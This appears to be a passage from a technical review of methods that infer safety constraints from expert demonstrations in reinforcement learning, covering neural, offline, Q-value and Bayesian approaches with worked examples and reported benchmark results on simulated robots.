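On the three routes it does something weaker. If no demonstrator uses a route, the route enters the penalty only when the agent takes it. Let $p$ be how often that happens, $\zeta$ the route's score, and $\delta'$ the weight of the penalty relative to the likelihood. The slope for the score is then

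$$p\left(\delta' - \frac{1}{\zeta}\right).$$

Because $p$ multiplies both parts, the penalty can slow the closing of every undemonstrated route, or stop it at the same score for all of them, but it can't close the lower bridge while leaving the ford open. The earlier penalty per forbidden route could do that. If the ford stays open here, it is mostly because the agent rarely goes there, so training may end before the ford's score has moved much. In a network, the routes also share weights, so the ford's score may follow the scores of similar places.

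Liu and colleagues describe a related difficulty. Training treats whatever the agent visits as infeasible and whatever the demonstrators visit as feasible, so states visited by both get conflicting signals, and safe states can end up with low scores. They point to a 2024 method by Peng and Billard that first selects the generated data that is most reliably infeasible, then trains the classifier only on that data and the demonstrations.

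### Alternating between the classifier and the agent

The full algorithm alternates between two kinds of training:

1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost, $1 - \zeta_\theta(\xi)$ per trajectory, within a budget $\alpha$.
2. Record the agent's trajectories.
3. Update the classifier several times, using the recordings, the demonstrations and the penalty.
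4. Return to the first step when the classifier has changed too much for the recordings to be useful.

A hard constraint would have a budget of zero, but no agent could meet it because the network's output never reaches exactly 1, which gives every trajectory some cost. Even a score of 0.9999 at each of 200 steps adds up to a cost of about 0.02. Anwar and colleagues therefore use a very small positive budget (their table of settings lists it as 0.0). A multiplier on the cost rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

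The same table gives the weight on randomness in the agent's behaviour as 0.0 too. The derivation needs that weight to be positive, because it assumes a noisy agent whose probabilities follow the exponential formula. The experiments trained the agents as if they were meant to be perfect optimisers.

Training an agent is the slow part, so the learner reuses each batch of recordings for up to ten updates of the classifier. After the first update the recordings come from an agent that obeyed slightly different scores. Importance sampling corrects for this by reweighting each recorded step by

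$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{\zeta_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{\zeta_{\text{old}}(s,a)}.$$

If a step's score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, the step counts half as much, because an agent under the new scores would take it less often. The correction is rough because it assumes that the partition function has barely changed and treats the steps of a trajectory as independent. Early stopping limits the error. The learner computes bounds on the KL divergence between the old and new agents, in both directions, and trains a new agent once either bound passes a threshold. On one of the simulated robots, Anwar and colleagues tested the method without the correction, without early stopping, and without either, and found that it needed both.

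### Robots behind an invisible wall

The first test is a track on an 11-by-11 grid, where the agent earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants it to travel clockwise, but an unconstrained agent earns more by stepping back and forth on a single dollar tile. The learner reproduced the intended laps from one 200-step demonstration.

The other two tests use Ant and HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with 18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions. Both robots earn reward for distance in either direction and move backwards more easily. In the true environment, everything beyond $x = -3$ is forbidden. With 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, the trained agents matched the expert's reward and obeyed the same constraint as the expert.

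A competing method that Anwar and colleagues adapted from generative adversarial imitation learning did the same. That approach trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. A plain classifier trained to separate expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent did much worse.

The methods differed more when their constraints were reused. Anwar and colleagues used the scores learned from Ant to train two new agents: an Ant with two disabled legs, and a point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10. About 40 per cent of that circle lies beyond the wall. Averaged over five runs, only agents trained with the new method's scores reached expert-level reward. Agents trained with either competitor's scores never broke the constraint, so a count of violations would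 have ranked those classifiers as perfect. But the classifiers forbade so much that the agents could not do their tasks and earned even less than agents trained with no constraints, whose episodes end when they cross the wall.

The point robot's success depended partly on the designers' choice of inputs. Most of Ant's 113 state dimensions describe its own body and don't apply to a point, so for this test the designers retrained the classifier on the two position coordinates alone. Any constraint it learned from the expert's behaviour therefore had to be about position.

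### What the relaxation gives up

The guarantee that greedy search achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible mass doesn't carry over to training a constraint function. It relies on adding whole constraints whose effects the learner can measure exactly. Gradient descent on a neural network can settle on a local optimum, and a different random starting point can lead to different constraints. Training is therefore not guaranteed to find the best set, or one within a known distance of it.

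Under the relaxation, demonstrations also can no longer rule out a constraint. Giving a score of 0.01 to one step of one demonstration out of 45 lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.10. The method therefore tolerates a demonstrator's mistakes better, but it can also forbid something an expert did in a demonstration.

A score between 0 and 1 discourages a trajectory without forbidding it. The score multiplies the trajectory's weight, which has the same effect on the likelihood as adding $\log \zeta$ to its reward, so a score of 0.05 is equivalent to subtracting about 3 from the reward. With that score on the lower bridge and 1 on the other routes, 26 per cent of agents still take the lower bridge under the formula. If the lower bridge's reward rose by 4, about 95 per cent would take it. The agent's own training is stricter, because each crossing counts as 0.95 towards an average limit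 of 0.01, which allows about one crossing in a hundred, whatever the reward. The agent that the algorithm trains therefore matches the one assumed in the gradient only when scores are close to 0 or 1.

Scores slightly below 1 also compound along a trajectory. If each of a thousand steps scores 0.99, their product is about 0.00004, so the trajectory can count as forbidden even though every step looks safe.

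The classifier classifies each step without using earlier steps, so it can't express the rule about drying off before recharging. Anwar and colleagues list further limits: the derivation holds only for deterministic environments, the method handles only hard constraints, and it needs an environment or simulator to train its agents in. Those agents break the constraint while learning it.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

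Letting half-trained agents experiment with a chemical plant or a car on a public road may be unacceptable. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced ICSDICE, which instead learns constraints from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations.

Its main tool, distribution correction, estimates how often a policy would visit each state-action pair relative to how often that pair occurs in the recordings. If a pair makes up 1 per cent of the recordings but would make up 3 per cent of the policy's behaviour, the learner gives each recorded instance a weight of 3. The learner can then estimate the policy's behaviour without running it.

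Quan and colleagues use this to estimate what they call superior distributions, patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's. They infer that part of this behaviour is forbidden, as with the shorter routes on the 5-by-5 grid. They also encourage sparse constraints, so that the inferred constraints are more likely to hold in a new environment.

However, weights cannot add behaviour that nobody recorded. Besides the demonstrations, ICSDICE therefore needs a second dataset from policies that may have broken the constraint. Its benchmark of five simulated robot tasks has about 50,000 recorded steps from experts and 200,000 from such policies. OSIL, a 2026 method by Burnwal, Bhatt and colleagues, does not need reward labels, but it also needs recordings of behaviour to avoid, which it uses to train a cost model.

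### Imagining better-paid behaviour

Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the reasoning without using the unsafe recordings. Their Counterfactual KKT, from October 2026, first trains a model of the dynamics on the expert's own steps. It then takes 24-step stretches from the demonstrations and generates 64 variations of each by adding random noise to the expert's actions. The model predicts where each variation would lead. The learner adds the predicted rewards to an estimate of what the agent could still earn afterwards, and keeps the variations that score higher than the expert's own actions. It trains a constraint network to give these variations high values, where a value above zero means forbidden.

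If the expert is optimal and both the model and the estimate of later reward are exact, every variation that the learner keeps must break the constraint somewhere. In practice the learner has information only about the expert's surroundings, so it has to extrapolate for the variations that stray furthest. Zhang and colleagues checked the kept variations against the true constraints and found that between 92 and 100 per cent, depending on the task, contained at least one violation. For some constraints, variations have to be long enough to reach a violation. In the HalfCheetah task with a wall, no variations were in violation after one step, but 83 per cent were by the last step.

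The second half of the training signal comes from applying the KKT conditions to the demonstrations to identify where the constraint is active. The method uses a loose version of these conditions that considers each step separately and computes the multipliers from a simple formula instead of solving for them, because training on whole trajectories produced infinite or undefined values on two tasks.

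Each signal fails without the other. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the 200,000 non-expert steps the learned constraint would allow:

| Task and constraint | Truly allowed | Variations only | KKT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.77 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 0.63 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 0.45 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| HalfCheetah, wall | 0.51 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
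| Walker, speed limit | 0.26 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

A learner that uses only the variations forbids everything, and one that uses only the KKT signal usually allows too much. Combining them comes closest on average to allowing the right share of steps, though it allows too few in all five tasks. A method can allow about the right share and still allow the wrong steps. When comparing a forbidden state with an allowed one, the combined method ranks them correctly 99 per cent of the time for HalfCheetah's wall but only 60 per cent of the time for Hopper, where chance is 50 per cent.

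In four two-dimensional mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing their shared area by the total area they cover. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. To put the methods on one scale, the researchers marked the 15 per cent of positions with each method's highest values as forbidden. The scores therefore measure how well each method ranks positions, not how well it would set its own threshold.

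On the five robot tasks, ICSDICE's agents violated the constraint for between 82 and 170 steps of each 1,000-step episode. Counterfactual KKT reduced this by between 35 per cent (HalfCheetah, from 83 steps to 54) and 97 per cent (Ant's speed limit, from 88 to 3). The phrase "without unsafe data" in the paper's title applies to learning the constraint. To match the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues then also trained the final agents on the 200,000 non-expert steps, after removing those the learned constraint forbade.

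The network's flexibility is still a disadvantage when the form of the constraint is known. In HalfCheetah, where the constraint was a wall, a mixed-integer program from the same paper was given that form and had to find only the wall's position. From one demonstration, it placed the wall at $-2.98$, and the true position was $-3$. ICSDICE, which was also set up to look for a wall and had extra data, placed it at $-1.23$.

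### Putting safety into the value of an action

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (February 2026) present SafeQIL, a method that does not output a constraint set. They object to judging whole trajectories, because one unfamiliar step can get an otherwise good trajectory rejected, while a large enough reward can make a doubtful one look attractive. SafeQIL instead evaluates each action by its Q-value, the total reward an agent can expect after taking it.

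A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The learner then mixes the task's reward $r$ with a safety penalty:

$$\phi(s)\, r(s,a) + \bigl(1 - \phi(s)\bigr) \log \phi(s).$$

A step that earns 1 point is worth 0.15 in a state with $\phi = 0.5$ and $-1.97$ in a state with $\phi = 0.1$. Because Q-values include future rewards, an agent in an unfamiliar state can still prefer actions that lead back to familiar ones. SafeQIL also matches each unfamiliar state with a demonstrated one and penalises any Q-value above the demonstrated step's, so that an untried shortcut doesn't look better than what the expert did.

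Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each of four simulated tasks. Cost counts safety violations, and the humans had none.

| Task | Cost, unconstrained agent | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, unconstrained agent | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Drive in circles | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
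| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30 to 93 per cent, and the 2021 method had higher costs than SafeQIL on all four tasks under both groups of settings Papadopoulos and Vouros tried. But on three tasks the humans committed no violations and got more reward than SafeQIL's agents, which gave up much of the reward and were still unsafe. The results also vary between runs. The cost of 70.1 for pressing buttons has a standard deviation of 73.0 over three runs. Removing the cap on Q-values in the goal task lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0 but raised its standard deviation from 2.7 to 14.0, so the cap seems to make training more consistent but not safer on average.

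SafeQIL treats behaviour as safe if it resembles the demonstrations, which is a softer form of forbidding everything unobserved. It also learns by acting in the environment, so it needs somewhere safe to make mistakes. It produces a policy with no separate constraint, so an engineer has no list of prohibitions to inspect or to give to a different robot.

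## Keeping a probability distribution over constraint sets

Most of the methods so far return a single constraint set, boundary, policy or set of network scores. Exact search leaves some cells undecided, but it doesn't estimate how likely each of those cells is to be forbidden. A Bayesian learner keeps the whole posterior, which gives every candidate constraint set a probability proportional to its likelihood times its prior, the probability it had before any demonstrations. The probability of a single constraint is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the sets that contain it.

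### Eight explanations for one route

In the example with six undemonstrated routes, greedy search forbade gravel, private land and marsh, although the demonstrator was allowed to walk on gravel. These three possible constraints give eight possible sets, few enough to list. Suppose each constraint has an independent prior probability of 0.2 and the learner has five demonstrations.

| Constraint set | Prior | Likelihood of five demonstrations | Posterior |
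|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Gravel | 0.128 | 0.00098 | 0.003 |
| Private land | 0.128 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| Marsh | 0.128 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| Gravel and private land | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Gravel and marsh | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Private land and marsh | 0.032 | 1 | 0.784 |
| All three | 0.008 | 1 | 0.196 |

The learner assigns a probability of 0.988 to private land being a constraint, the same to marsh, and 0.215 to gravel. It has identified the two real constraints with near certainty but has learned almost nothing about gravel, which is not a constraint.

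Gravel's probability first rises above 0.2, to 0.34 after one demonstration and 0.37 after two, because a ban on gravel would account for four of the six missing routes. It then falls as evidence builds up for the other two constraints, which leave no missing routes for a gravel ban to explain. Greedy search picks gravel for the same reason as the initial rise, but cannot undo that choice.

As more demonstrators take the same route, the probability that gravel is forbidden will settle at its prior of 0.2. With a prior of 0.5 for each constraint, it would be 0.505 after five demonstrations. At a probability of 0.215, a gravel shortcut that saves one minute is worth taking unless the penalty for crossing forbidden gravel is equivalent to more than about 4.7 minutes. At 0.505, the limit is about 2 minutes. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the decision depends largely on the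 choice of prior.

### Penalties and thresholds as priors

Methods that return a single set also depend on a prior, even if nobody calls it one. If each of $n$ possible constraints is present with probability $p$, independently, then

$$\log P(C) = n \log(1-p) - |C| \log \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The first term is the same for every set. The second charges a fixed price for each constraint, so subtracting a penalty $\alpha$ per constraint from the log-likelihood is equivalent to using the prior

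$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha}}.$$

A penalty of 1 corresponds to a prior of 0.27. In the bridge example, a learner with that penalty began to forbid the ford after 21 demonstrations had avoided it. A Bayesian learner with the same prior reaches a probability of one half that the ford is forbidden at the same point. Its probability changes by about a percentage point per demonstration before and after that, while the penalised learner switches from allowing the ford to forbidding it in a single step.

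Using no penalty corresponds to $p = 0.5$. Under the uniform prior that Scobee and Sastry assume, applied to sets of cells on their 81-cell grid, the expected number of forbidden cells is about 40, so the prior is not as neutral as it sounds.

Their stopping rule implies a different prior, and one that changes with the amount of data. For the KL divergence to fall by more than the threshold $d$, the total log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations has to rise by more than $Nd$. That is a price of $Nd$ per constraint, or a prior of

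$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Nd}}.$$

At $d = 0.1$, the implied prior is 0.48 with one demonstration, 0.27 with ten and 0.00005 with a hundred, so the same threshold goes from lax to very strict as data accumulates. The evidence required to forbid the ford grows faster than the evidence that it is forbidden. A learner with a fixed prior, by contrast, would eventually reach a conclusion about the ford, or about the diagonal move that the search missed on the grid.

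Reading the threshold as a prior also helps explain an earlier failure. With twelve equally good routes, eleven of them closed, greedy search stopped at the empty set because closing any one route gained only 0.087, less than the threshold of 0.1. With ten demonstrations, that threshold implies a prior probability of 0.27 that any given route is closed. Under that prior, the posterior probability that all eleven routes are closed is 0.96. The evidence as a whole was strong enough for this threshold, but the search failed because it compared the threshold with the gain from one closure at a time.

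### Flipping one constraint at a time

The 9-by-9 grid has $2^{81}$ sets of cells, too many for a learner to list or to compute the sum that makes their probabilities total one. Papadimitriou and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution using only the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates, in which the sum cancels. Their method, Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2022.

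BICRL gives each possible constraint a switch that is on or off. It also has an unknown penalty, which the agent pays each time it violates a constraint. For a candidate set $C$ and penalty $r_p$, let $Q(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, penalties included. The likelihood is a product over the recorded state-action pairs:

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C, r_p) = \prod_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}.$$

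The sampler then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a constraint at random and flip its switch, or, every so often, change the penalty by a small random amount.
2. Recompute the $Q$-values and the likelihood.
3. If the new candidate is more probable than the old one, move to it. If it is less probable, move to it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. Record the current candidate, whether or not it has changed.

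In the long run, the share of recorded candidates in which a switch is on equals the posterior probability of that constraint.

In the gravel example, suppose the sampler has reached the set that greedy search returns. Switching gravel off leaves the likelihood at 1 and makes the prior four times as high, so the sampler always accepts that change. It accepts switching gravel back on one time in four. The sampler can therefore undo an early mistake, and it spends about four times as long without the gravel constraint as with it.

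The likelihood has other advantages over the one that greedy search uses. Each recorded pair contributes a separate factor, so BICRL can learn from fragments of trajectories and even from unconnected state-action pairs. $Q$-values average over chance outcomes, so BICRL can handle random environments. And because a violation reduces the agent's reward instead of being impossible, one careless demonstrator can't rule out a real constraint. Suppose nine people take the upper bridge and one takes the lower. A prohibition on the lower bridge has a likelihood of zero, but a penalty of 5 on it makes the ten choices almost five million times as likely as they would be with no constraint. The disadvantage, as with any penalty, is that a large enough reward can outweigh the constraint.

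Papadimitriou and colleagues found that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier constraint-learning methods and that the policies trained on them were safer. They also developed a hierarchical version, which infers constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combines them. This can greatly reduce the number of sets to consider. For example, if an 81-cell grid is divided into nine blocks of nine cells, each block has 512 possible constraint sets, for a total of 4,608, compared with $2^{81}$ for the whole grid. But shorter routes often cross several blocks, and a learner that processes one block at a time may miss the evidence they provide.

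### When good explanations lie far apart

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same kind of sampling to rewards. It says the method's main attraction is that it assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior and, given enough computation, produces samples from the true posterior. The amount of computation needed depends on whether the sampler can get from one good explanation to another by small changes.

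Suppose travellers can leave a town by the east or west gate and then take the hill road or the valley road, which makes four routes. A fifth route goes by boat. All five are equally good, yet twenty demonstrators all take the boat. Closing both gates or closing both roads would explain this perfectly. If each closure has a prior probability of 0.01, each pair has a posterior probability of 49 per cent, and most of the rest is spread over sets of three closures.

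A sampler that has reached the set with both gates closed can't easily move to the set with both roads closed. Reopening either gate first would make twenty boat trips very unlikely. Closing the roads first keeps the likelihood at 1, but each extra closure makes the set 99 times less probable. On average, the sampler needs about 40,000 steps to cross. A run of 2,000 steps would most likely never cross, and its samples would suggest that both gates are almost certainly closed and both roads almost certainly open. With three gates and three roads, crossing would take about a hundred times as many steps.

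Starting several runs from different random sets can expose the problem, because some will settle on the gates and others on the roads. But even if all the runs agree, they may have missed the same alternative.

Even with a perfect sampler, a learner can go wrong if it keeps only one probability per constraint. Here each gate and each road is closed with probability 0.505. A planner that treated these as independent would give the route through the east gate and along the hill road a 0.245 probability of being open. The true probability is less than one in a million, because both explanations close that route. Variational inference, which fits a distribution of a form chosen in advance, takes less computation than sampling but makes the same error if that form treats constraints as independent.

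### Learning from ranked demonstrations

BICRL has to solve a planning problem at every step. On a small grid this takes microseconds, but on a simulated robot it could mean training a new policy thousands of times. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, remove that cost by changing the data. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. If $\bar{r}_i$ is the average reward per step of demonstration $i$, including penalties, the probability that the person prefers $i$ to $j$ is

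$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar{r}_i}}{e^{\beta \bar{r}_i} + e^{\beta \bar{r}_j}}.$$

The learner can score a candidate constraint set just by adding up penalties along trajectories it already has. Sorting 180 demonstrations into three groups of 60 also produces 10,800 pairwise comparisons, which would be tedious to make one by one.

Here every feature has its own switch and its own penalty, so the method can represent hitting a pedestrian as worse than hitting a branch. Rankings alone are weak evidence about how much worse, because once the penalties put the groups of demonstrations in the right order, making all the penalties heavier fits that order at least as well. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore require a preferred demonstration to score higher than a less preferred one by a margin, and ask the person for the relative size of the gaps between groups. They run the inference with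 several sets of margins and keep one that reproduces those gaps.

They tested this on a point moving in two dimensions past two forbidden regions, with true penalties of 10 and 100. Without margins, the method picked out the two features that were constraints. An earlier preference-learning method, which has no switches, also gave weight to features that were not constraints. When the person added that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad, the inferred penalties moved closer to the true ones.

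On HalfCheetah and Ant, the preference-based learner had to find the position of a wall, at 8 for one robot and 10 for the other. Its mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20, so it was typically off by less than half a unit. An earlier method for soft constraints had mean squared errors of 70 and 103, which put its walls near the robots' starting positions. The earlier method also took about six hours, compared with less than one for the preference-based learner. But the preference-based learner received 100 safe demonstrations and 100 that it knew to be worse, while the earlier method received 200 that were supposed to be good, some of which crossed the wall. This made the preference-based learner's task much easier, because someone had already separated the trajectories that crossed the wall from those that didn't.

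The published algorithm accepts or rejects candidates using only their likelihoods, which amounts to a prior of 0.5 for every switch. It returns only the most probable switches and penalties. The experiments compare these with the true values, so they show that sampling can find a good answer, but they don't show that the probabilities are reliable.

### Asking for a level of confidence

A user may not want a full distribution. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that takes demonstrations and a desired confidence level. It returns a constraint that is at least as restrictive as the true one, with that level of confidence. It can also flag when there are too few demonstrations, so that the user can collect more.

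This guarantee is easy to satisfy by itself, since forbidding everything unobserved meets it whenever the demonstrators never break a constraint. A second requirement makes it useful: a policy that obeys the constraint must also perform well enough. If the learner can't meet both requirements, it needs more data. In the ford example, a cautious constraint would keep the ford closed, and the user would ask for more demonstrations only if some task required crossing it.

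Xu and Liu's uncertainty-aware method, also from 2024, handles two sources of uncertainty separately. The first is chance, which can lead a careful agent into danger no matter how many demonstrations the learner has seen. The method accounts for this by modelling the whole distribution of future costs instead of only their average. The second is a lack of data about places that the demonstrations don't cover, which the method addresses by generating additional trajectories with a neural network. These trajectories can steady the network's predictions, but they contain no new observations of what an expert avoids. Liu and colleagues group the method with others for demonstrations that cover only part of an environment.

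### Inferring a robot partner's limits

When many similar problems are likely, a learner can do most of the computation in advance by training a network on simulated cases with known constraints. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that carry objects together. A helper watches a robot with unknown physical limits, such as a slow joint, carry an object with a second robot. The helper then replaces the second robot and has to help carry an object around obstacles that were not in the demonstrations.

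Their networks score candidate constraints from a fixed list by how well each explains the recorded movements of both robots. The helper adds the logarithm of each candidate's prior to its score and converts the totals into a belief, which is a set of probabilities that sum to one. In the simplest of three simulated settings, two agents push the ends of a rod. The network predicts the value of each possible push, and the helper computes the likelihood from those values. It also averages over 49 combinations of how carefully the two agents might choose their actions, so it doesn't have to know $\beta$ in advance. This would take too long with robot arms, so there the networks estimate the scores directly.

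The lists stay short because Ye and colleagues limit how constraints can combine. An arm with a fixed base has 18 possible joint restrictions, which would make 262,144 sets if they could combine freely. Allowing at most two at a time leaves 172. For arms on mobile bases, 19 arm constraints and 25 base constraints make 475 combinations.

The error in the table below is the average share of entries that differ between the inferred and true limits, each written as a list of zeros and ones. Successes are out of 27 trials with obstacles.

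| Setting | Candidates | Error, one demonstration | Error, eight demonstrations | Successes, no inference | Successes, inferred limits | Successes, true limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | 2,665 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Fixed arms | 172 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0 | 23 | 24 |
| Mobile arms | 475 | 0.190 | 0.009 | 7 | 17 | 19 |

With eight demonstrations, the helper did nearly as well as one given the true limits. A policy trained to copy the demonstrations failed every trial with obstacles, so the inferred limits, unlike the recorded movements, carried over to new tasks.

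Data from both robots helped because a teammate compensates for a weak partner, and that effort is visible even when the object moves normally. For the fixed arms, a network given data from only the constrained robot made about twice as many errors as one given data from both. For the rod, this advantage had disappeared by four demonstrations.

The main competing method is a weak baseline for the fixed arms. Its error was 0.074 however many demonstrations it received. The three test robots had one, one and two restrictions out of 18, so a learner that always answered "no restrictions" would have the same error.

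The test is favourable in other ways. Each setting has only three test robots, the simulated robots choose their actions according to the model the helper assumes, and the helper knows the goals and the dynamics. It is less clear what the belief contributes beyond its most probable entry. The helper plans with several candidates for the rod and the fixed arms, but with only the most probable one for the mobile arms. Ye and colleagues don't compare the two ways of planning in the same setting. They also don't check whether candidates given a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time, which isn't guaranteed for the arms because their scores come from networks and not from an exact likelihood. A fixed arm with three failing joints isn't on the list of 172, so the helper would give its true condition a probability of zero, whatever it saw.

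## Whether behaviour absent from the demonstrations was forbidden

If no demonstrator has ever crossed gravel, a Bayesian learner can remain very uncertain about whether gravel is forbidden, but a robot that reaches a gravel road still has to cross it or turn back. Researchers disagree about which it should do.

Scobee and Sastry treat behaviour absent from the demonstrations as permitted unless forbidding it clearly improves the fit. Agents skip almost everything in an environment for reasons unrelated to constraints, so a learner that treated every omission as a prohibition would return the trivial answer, forbidding everything not demonstrated. The risk of their approach is that the learner can miss a real constraint and permit unsafe behaviour, as with the diagonal move on the 9-by-9 grid.

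Lindner and colleagues forbid every policy that isn't a mixture of demonstrated ones, because without further assumptions they can't guarantee that any larger set is safe. If this rules out safe policies, the learner may be less useful, as when their simulated car stopped before the crossroads. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that such a learner can only replay what the experts did and may perform very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues proved that this loss of performance disappears as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators are optimal, the rewards depend linearly on the same features as the costs, and new tasks resemble the demonstrated ones. But their bound on the number of demonstrations needed is large. If the true safe set has 100 corners, the bound is about 15,200 demonstrations for 95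 per cent confidence that the restriction doesn't reduce performance.

Chou and colleagues mark a cell as unknown if no demonstrator visited it and the evidence doesn't guarantee that it is unsafe. This avoids wrongly marking the cell as safe or unsafe, but whoever plans the route still has to decide whether to enter it. A delivery robot that wrongly avoids a pavement takes a detour, while one that wrongly crosses a railway line may cause a crash. To weigh such risks, the planner needs to know how strong the evidence is that the cell is unsafe.

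### How much an absence proves

Suppose the learner's current model gives a total probability of $q$ to the trajectories that use some state or action, and none of $N$ demonstrations uses it. As in greedy search, forbidding it multiplies the probability of each demonstration by $1/(1-q)$, so the likelihood of all $N$ rises by the factor

$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{forbidden})}{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{allowed})} = (1-q)^{-N}.$$

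Its reciprocal, $(1-q)^N$, is the chance that $N$ agents who were free to use the state or action all happened not to.

| Share of behaviour removed, $q$ | Factor after 100 demonstrations | Probability of the constraint, from a prior of 0.2 | Demonstrations needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.41 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 38,000 | 0.9999 | 29 |

A behaviour's absence from a hundred demonstrations is almost conclusive evidence that it was forbidden if one in ten agents would otherwise have done it, but very weak evidence if only one in a thousand would have. In practice, a learner can therefore discover only those constraints that forbid behaviour agents would otherwise show fairly often.

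The factor is accurate only if the model that supplies $q$ is accurate. Suppose the learner's model predicts that one traveller in ten would take a hill road if it were allowed, but travellers dislike hills and only one in a hundred would. After 100 travellers have avoided the road, the learner calculates a factor of 38,000 in favour of a prohibition, when the correct factor is 2.7. The error grows with more demonstrations until somebody takes the road. The false positives that Shah and colleagues found in unvisited cells could arise in the same way.

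### Why proof reaches only one step deep

Chou and colleagues try to prove that states are unsafe rather than estimate the probability that they are. In 2018 they proved a limit on how much of an unsafe region a learner can identify in this way. If the system moves at most $\Delta x$ in one time step, every state that the learner can guarantee to be unsafe lies within $\Delta x$ of the region's boundary.

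As on the grid, proving that a state is unsafe requires a lower-cost trajectory whose other states are all known to be safe. The state just before the unsafe one is therefore outside the unsafe region, so the unsafe state is at most one step inside it.

If a robot takes steps of up to half a metre, the most a learner can prove forbidden in a circular pond with a radius of five metres is the outer half metre, which is 19 per cent of the pond's area. With steps half as long, the figure falls below 10 per cent, and in continuous time the learner can prove only the shoreline forbidden. The gap hardly matters to the same robot, because it can't reach the middle of the pond without first landing in the outer ring. A robot with a longer stride could step over the ring into water that the learner had never marked as forbidden.

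The learner may not be able to prove that even the whole ring is forbidden. On the 5-by-5 grid, two cells stayed undecided, both within one step of the boundary. Restrictive dynamics also reduce what the learner can prove. If only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal, there is no trajectory with a lower objective value to compare with the demonstration. The learner can prove that points deeper inside the region are forbidden only by assuming something about its shape, such as that it is a single interval.

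### Demonstrations of many tasks

Another way to get more evidence is to vary the demonstrators' task. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. These tasks have different rewards but share the same constraint.

Varied tasks help rule out false constraints, because a demonstrator on one task may visit places that demonstrators on other tasks had no reason to visit. They also help reveal real constraints, because a constraint that hardly matters for one task may forbid a very tempting action in another. Suppose that, if it were allowed, one agent in a thousand would use the grid's upward-left diagonal when the goal is to the right, but 30 per cent would use it when the goal is in the upper-left corner. Ten demonstrations of the second task that avoid the diagonal multiply the likelihood of a prohibition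 by 35. It would take about 3,600 demonstrations of the first task to do the same.

Kim and colleagues' method is a game between a constraint function and a set of policies, one for each task. Each policy earns as much reward as it can without exceeding a limit on its cost under the current constraint function $c$. The learner then changes the function to make the policies look as costly as possible compared with the experts, by increasing

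$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c)\bigr],$$

where $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi_k$ and $\pi_k^E$ are the learned and expert policies for task $k$. Raising the cost of a place that an expert visited on any task reduces the sum, so the function has less to gain from forbidding it.

One experiment tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalised for it, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and then averaging their outputs or taking the highest didn't work either. One network trained on the pooled data approximately recovered the maze. Its policies matched the experts, although they were tested on the same ten tasks that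 had supplied the demonstrations.

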